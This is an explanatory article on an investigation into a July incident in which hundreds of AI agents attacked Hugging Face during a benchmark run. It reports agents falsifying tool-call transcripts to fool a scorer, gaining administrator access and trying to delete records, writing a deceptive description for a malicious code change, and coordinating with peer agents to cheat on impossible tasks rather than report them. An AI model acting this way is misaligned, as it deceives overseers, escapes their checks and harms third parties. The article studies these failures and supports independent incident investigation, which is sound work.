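Sometimes the records show when something happened but not why. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including the most important coordinators, stopped at the same moment. The agents hadn't been discussing a common deadline, so Wijk and colleagues suspect that an outside process ended the runs, but they don't know what it was. The agents' transcripts don't identify the process, though OpenAI's server records might well do so.

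### Falsified entries

The agents also interfered with the records. The investigators found clear evidence of falsified tool calls in at least 96 transcripts, or about 7%. In these, the transcript misrepresents what the agent ran or what came back. In one case, the recorded command should have printed "REAL", but the recorded output was "SPOOFTEST".

According to the agents' chains of thought, they did this to fool the program that would score their work. They believed it would read their transcripts and reject any success they hadn't achieved in the intended way, but OpenAI's scorer didn't read the transcripts.

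All the falsified entries that the investigators found were small, obvious tests. This is only partly reassuring, because careful falsification would be harder to find and the automated search had missed some known cases. However, setting up a falsified call left traces in the same transcript. The investigators also argue that if agents had moved on to large-scale falsification, they should have found some moderately severe cases. They saw no sign that agents had managed to rewrite earlier entries, although many had that goal.

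Agents could also have altered the message board before OpenAI copied it on 20 July, because by then they had gained administrator access to the system that held it. Wijk and colleagues think significant changes are unlikely, partly because all the deletion attempts they saw had failed.

People who rely on a log usually assume that the system it records can't alter it. When that system is an agent that can run programs, someone has to make sure it can't, for instance by recording each command outside the computer the agent controls. METR argued in October 2026 that developers should treat the tools they use to observe AI systems as security-critical infrastructure.

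### Errors by the AI analysts

Nobody could have read all the transcripts in six days, so the investigators gave most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents used about $400,000 worth of computing and wrote well over a thousand pages. People then checked selected passages.

These analysts made serious mistakes. One left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. For example, one agent wrote a harmless-looking description for a malicious change to Hugging Face's code, and the analyst's summary did not make clear that the description was deceptive.

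GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack, running about 5% of the agents involved. Wijk and colleagues didn't catch it lying in its analysis, but aren't confident they would have. They believe a competent person with enough time would have avoided most of its errors. These errors matter more for judgements about why agents acted than for the sequence of events, which can be checked by matching messages with the actions that posted them.

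### Why the agents attacked

The investigators inferred the agents' motives mainly from the reasons they wrote before acting. An AI analyst examined 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour for newcomers, and noted every reason it found:

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
| --- | --- |
| Information about the scoring program, its code, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions or other agents' transcripts in private datasets | 89 |
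| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the software they had to exploit | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The analyst judged that the main motive was the scoring program for about 60 of them and solutions or transcripts for about 30. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring program worked.

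Earlier reports had given a different motive. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* said the goal was to steal test solutions. It also reported that Hugging Face had counted about 17,600 automated actions in its forensic analysis. The chains of thought make it possible to tell the two motives apart. A list of actions could hardly do so, because an agent looking for solutions and one looking for the scorer's code might both download the same private dataset.

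Other evidence supports the newer explanation. The agents had already worked out how to produce the secret codes that served as proof of success, so stealing those codes would have gained them little. Many were confident that their tasks were impossible by the intended method. They were often right, since the benchmark's creators estimate that this is true of 30% to 40% of its target programs.

The exact percentages are less reliable. The investigators didn't have time to check the classifications carefully, and they say the two leading motives were often hard to separate, since an agent could want other agents' transcripts for either reason. The sample also included only agents that joined. If agents that stayed out wrote about the scorer just as often, an interest in the scorer wouldn't explain who joined. An agent might also have joined largely because hundreds of others had, without mentioning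 it.

Researchers could test the explanation more directly by running the same model on the same tasks in a simulated environment, telling half of the agents that the scorer doesn't read transcripts, and comparing how many in each group attack. Wijk and colleagues couldn't do this with the unreleased research model that ran about 95% of the agents involved, so the evidence for the motive comes almost entirely from reading transcripts. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident, and said that its own researchers couldn't use it either.

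*If we had a misalignment warning shot* argues that a harmful action isn't enough to show that a model knowingly acted against its developer's wishes. When researchers have looked more closely at worrying behaviour, they have mostly found benign explanations.

The transcripts are fairly strong evidence against the benign explanation that the agents thought the attack was part of their task. In a sample of 10 to 30 transcripts, the investigators found that agents often described what they or others were doing as unintended, and found none that had concluded the attack was allowed. One agent acknowledged that the attack was out of scope, then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few agents held back, including one that called the activity malicious and decided to avoid it.

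### Where the behaviour came from

The investigation explains least about the origin of the behaviour. The agreed scope excluded how it arose in training, and OpenAI removed some details of the main model's training and use from the published report.

A researcher pointed out that OpenAI had trained the agents to collaborate with other agents in certain cases, which could explain why they followed requests on the board so readily. OpenAI has also said that agents had been using unsanctioned message boards during training since May. If agents that used the boards earned higher rewards, training may have strengthened the habit. Testing this would require comparing the rewards of training runs with and without such messages, and the July transcripts can't substitute for that comparison.

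Wijk and colleagues explain how the benchmark contributed. Impossible tasks led agents to look for ways to cheat, and there were enough agents, running for long enough, to organise large projects. This is a plausible account of the conditions, but they didn't test it by running the agents only on solvable tasks. It also doesn't explain why the model cheated on impossible tasks instead of reporting that they were impossible.

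### METR's proposals

On 28 July 2026, shortly before the investigation began, METR published proposals for how outside researchers should examine such incidents. According to The Decoder, METR wants companies to record them systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth. Independent researchers would lead these investigations or at least review them thoroughly. METR had already documented 44 incidents at major developers in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions.

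The proposed investigations would cover both the behaviour itself and its causes. Besides establishing what the agents did and why, researchers would ask whether they would have done something worse in other circumstances. They would also try to trace the behaviour to particular reinforcement-learning runs, and assess whether the developer's planned remedies would work. The Hugging Face investigation had only part of the access that this would take:

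| Access that METR proposes | Hugging Face investigation |
| --- | --- |
| Run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour | Could use GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the main model |
| Complete transcripts, or the environments needed to reconstruct events | Transcripts with a bit over 90% of the activity on the main board |
| Interviews with staff | Spoke to nine researchers in some depth |
| Automated searches of training data for similar incidents | Outside the agreed scope |
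| Retraining without parts of the training data, for the most thorough investigations | Outside the agreed scope |

The items in the last two rows bear most directly on the behaviour's origin. A search of the training data, for example, could show how often agents had behaved similarly before July. METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggests publishing basic facts from a narrower one first.

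Even when investigators have access to an agent's records, outside readers may be unable to check their conclusions. OpenAI agreed the seven questions with Wijk and colleagues in advance and could remove non-public information from their report. They say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note otherwise. But it let them publish only thirty excerpts from the raw chains of thought, so they had to paraphrase many others. Readers can follow their argument about the agents' motives, but can't repeat the classification of the 100 agents that it partly relies on.
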